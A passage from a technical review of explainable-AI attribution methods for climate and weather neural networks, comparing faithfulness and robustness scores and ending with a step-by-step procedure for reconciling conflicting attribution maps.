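The faithfulness ranking for the fully connected network matches the ranking from the ocean benchmark well. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule lead on both, and the gradient does badly on both. Because the data, task and scoring all differed, the match is some evidence that deletion tests can identify good attribution methods. This evidence is limited, though, because Input×Gradient and the z rule should produce the same map in a ReLU network, and sensitivity methods would do badly on any test of contributions.

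For convolutional networks, the two kinds of test give conflicting results. Mamalakis and colleagues found composite LRP the most accurate method on the circles and squares, well ahead of Input×Gradient. Bommer and colleagues found that its robustness came with a loss of faithfulness, which they present as contradicting the earlier result.

But the two groups tested different composite rules. Mamalakis and colleagues combined the z rule with alpha-1-beta-0, whereas Bommer and colleagues describe a combination of the epsilon and gamma rules with a special rule for the input layer. The shapes also suit composite LRP better than temperature maps do, because each shape has a single sign. Without a true map for the temperature task, nobody can tell how much of the contradiction comes from the rule, the data or the score.

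Ranking methods by other properties gives quite different results from ranking them against the known answers. The gradient does very well on randomisation but scores zero for contributions on the ocean benchmark. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which gave the entire Atlantic the wrong sign on one synthetic map, ranked first for localisation on the fully connected network. Averaging the five properties into a single grade would therefore reward methods for qualities that have little to do with getting the contributions right.

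### Whether the scores ask for the right things

Higgs and colleagues object to requiring robustness for dynamical systems. Near a tipping point, or in the region between the lobes of the Lorenz attractor, a tiny change in the state changes what happens next, and a correct explanation should change with it. A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect robustness score.

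The objection is weaker for the task of Bommer and colleagues. A network that estimates the decade should ignore small fluctuations between simulations, so an explanation that changes sharply with them would be suspicious. The objection applies more strongly to weather forecasts, where a recent experiment measured the instability directly.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) tests gradient methods on a network that forecasts weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid of about 2.5 km. The gradient maps show how predicted rain over Paris depends on the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. Moderate noise in the wind data made the forecasts less than 1% worse but moved the centre of the gradient map by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid cells. When the network fed its own forecasts back in for five hours, the shift reached about 115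 km.

A gradient calculated at the noisy input is the network's exact sensitivity there, so the sensitivity itself must have moved. The paper treats this movement as a failure of the attribution method, but it may be a flaw in the network or a reasonable response to a different wind field. The noise is also independent from cell to cell, unlike real wind errors.

The paper's remedy combines the shifted maps into a consensus by moving their patterns together instead of averaging them cell by cell. Across 100 heavy-rain events, this reduced one measure of instability to about a twentieth of Smooth Gradient's. Faithfulness barely improved. For the five-hour forecasts, the new method scored 0.762 on a version of ROAD in which higher is better, compared with 0.757 for one of the standard methods, with standard errors of about 0.017. This deletion test therefore gives little reason to think that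 the steadier maps describe the network better.

The same experiment shows that maps with similar scores on a deletion test can look different. For one-hour forecasts, Integrated Gradients, Smooth Gradient and VarGrad (which maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean) all scored about 0.81 for faithfulness. Their Gini indices ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, so some maps concentrated importance in fewer places than others.

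ROAD only partly resolves the earlier objection by Higgs and colleagues that altering inputs separately breaks physical balances. Interpolating from neighbours keeps a temperature map fairly smooth, but it would not keep wind and pressure in balance on a map with several variables. Once half of the cells are removed, the large-scale pattern may also be unrealistic.

### Looking inside the network instead

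O'Loughlin and colleagues think better scores for attribution maps won't be enough. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. *Instrumental* understanding means knowing how well a model performs. *Statistical* understanding means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what attribution maps offer. *Component-level* understanding means being able to name the part of the model responsible for a success or failure.

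Climate scientists have long sought the third kind in physics-based models. In the 1990s, Gleckler and co-workers found that several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat partly in the wrong direction. They suspected that the models' clouds were the cause. When they replaced the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed values, the implied direction was correct.

O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a similar repair to a neural weather model whose forecasts became unstable in under ten days. The developers traced the problem to the network's Fourier transform, which treats the globe as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, and so handles the poles badly. Replacing it with a transform designed for a sphere kept the model stable for up to a year. An attribution map could have shown odd behaviour near the poles, but not that the transform caused it.

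In another example, Beucler and co-workers trained neural networks to imitate convection in a climate model. One network had built-in layers that forced it to conserve energy and water. It was less accurate than an unconstrained network in the climate they had trained on, but more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. A third network had no such layers but was penalised during training for breaking the conservation laws, and it also did well in the warmer climate. The layers were therefore not essential for doing well there, though they make it easier to explain why the laws hold.

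O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that Bommer and colleagues' scores could help establish trust, but describe them as one input–output comparison used to make sense of another. In their view, the scores complement component-level understanding but can't replace it.

A forecaster who wants to know which part of the ocean made this winter's forecast warm needs some form of attribution, because the question is about inputs. Knowing that the network conserves energy doesn't answer it. Input–output methods can also find faults. Researchers discovered GraphCast's exaggerated response to moisture by comparing gradients with a conventional model.

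Many networks also have no interpretable components. O'Loughlin and colleagues counted 178 papers on AI in three climate and weather journals and classed 132 as black-box applications. They recommend that climate scientists help build the networks they use. This is good advice for new projects, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

Finding components can also require the same kind of test that causes trouble for attribution maps. In one of their examples, researchers switched off groups of neurons in an image-generating network, and trees or doors disappeared from the pictures. This is a deletion test inside the network, and a network with some neurons set to zero may be in a state that never occurs in normal use. In a related experiment described by Higgs and colleagues, Fear and co-workers (2025) studied a network trained on physics simulations and found directions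 inside it that correspond to concepts such as vortices. Adding the vortex direction created vortices, and subtracting it suppressed them. The same directions also worked for other physical systems. Whether this would work in an operational weather model is unknown.

O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that even in physics-based models, components interact so strongly that researchers can't always trace a result to one of them. They add that a reliable statistical relationship can be more useful than knowing what a single component does. In practice, it seems best to use the network's structure to judge attribution maps where it gives a definite answer. For example, if a convolutional network's output can depend only on cells within 500 km, a map that credits a cell 2,000 km away must be wrong.

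### What to do with two conflicting maps

1. Check that both maps explain the same output of the same trained network for the same input. For a classifier, this includes the class and whether the output is taken before or after the softmax. Then run each method twice. If a method that uses random sampling disagrees with itself as much as with the other method, it needs more samples.

2. Work out what each map measures. If one shows sensitivities and the other contributions, they don't conflict, and the scientific question determines which to use.

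3. Recalculate both with the same baseline. For methods whose attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x̄), check the sum.

4. Add up both maps over the same blocks of cells, using several block sizes. If the maps agree for large blocks but not for single cells, report only what they say about the large blocks. Adding up the cells may not be enough when inputs interact, so methods that accept groups should also be run on whole blocks.

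5. Look for known faults. A map with only one sign may come from the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, and a blank area where the input is close to zero may come from any method that multiplies by the input. Discard a map for the regions that its fault affects.

6. If the maps still disagree about a region, test the network directly. Choose a realistic baseline map and run the network on four inputs: the baseline, the actual map, the baseline with the actual values in the disputed region, and the actual map with baseline values in that region.

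Suppose the network outputs 0 for the baseline, 1.3 for the actual map, 0.5 for the baseline with the region added and 1.0 for the actual map with the region removed. Adding the region then raises the output by 0.5, and removing it lowers the output by 0.3. The average, 0.4, is the region's exact Shapley value when the rest of the map counts as one other input. If one attribution map gives the region a total of 0.4 and the other gives −0.2, the first clearly agrees better with the test. Blending the values at the region's edge avoids an abrupt jump unlike anything in the network's training data, and repeating the test with other realistic baselines shows whether the result depends on the choice of baseline.

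7. If adding and removing the region have effects of opposite sign, the region's influence depends on the rest of the map. Both attribution maps may then be correct by their own conventions. Report the two effects separately, because no single number for the region can describe them both.

8. Before drawing a conclusion about the climate, retrain the network several times and repeat the test, since another equally accurate network may use the region differently.
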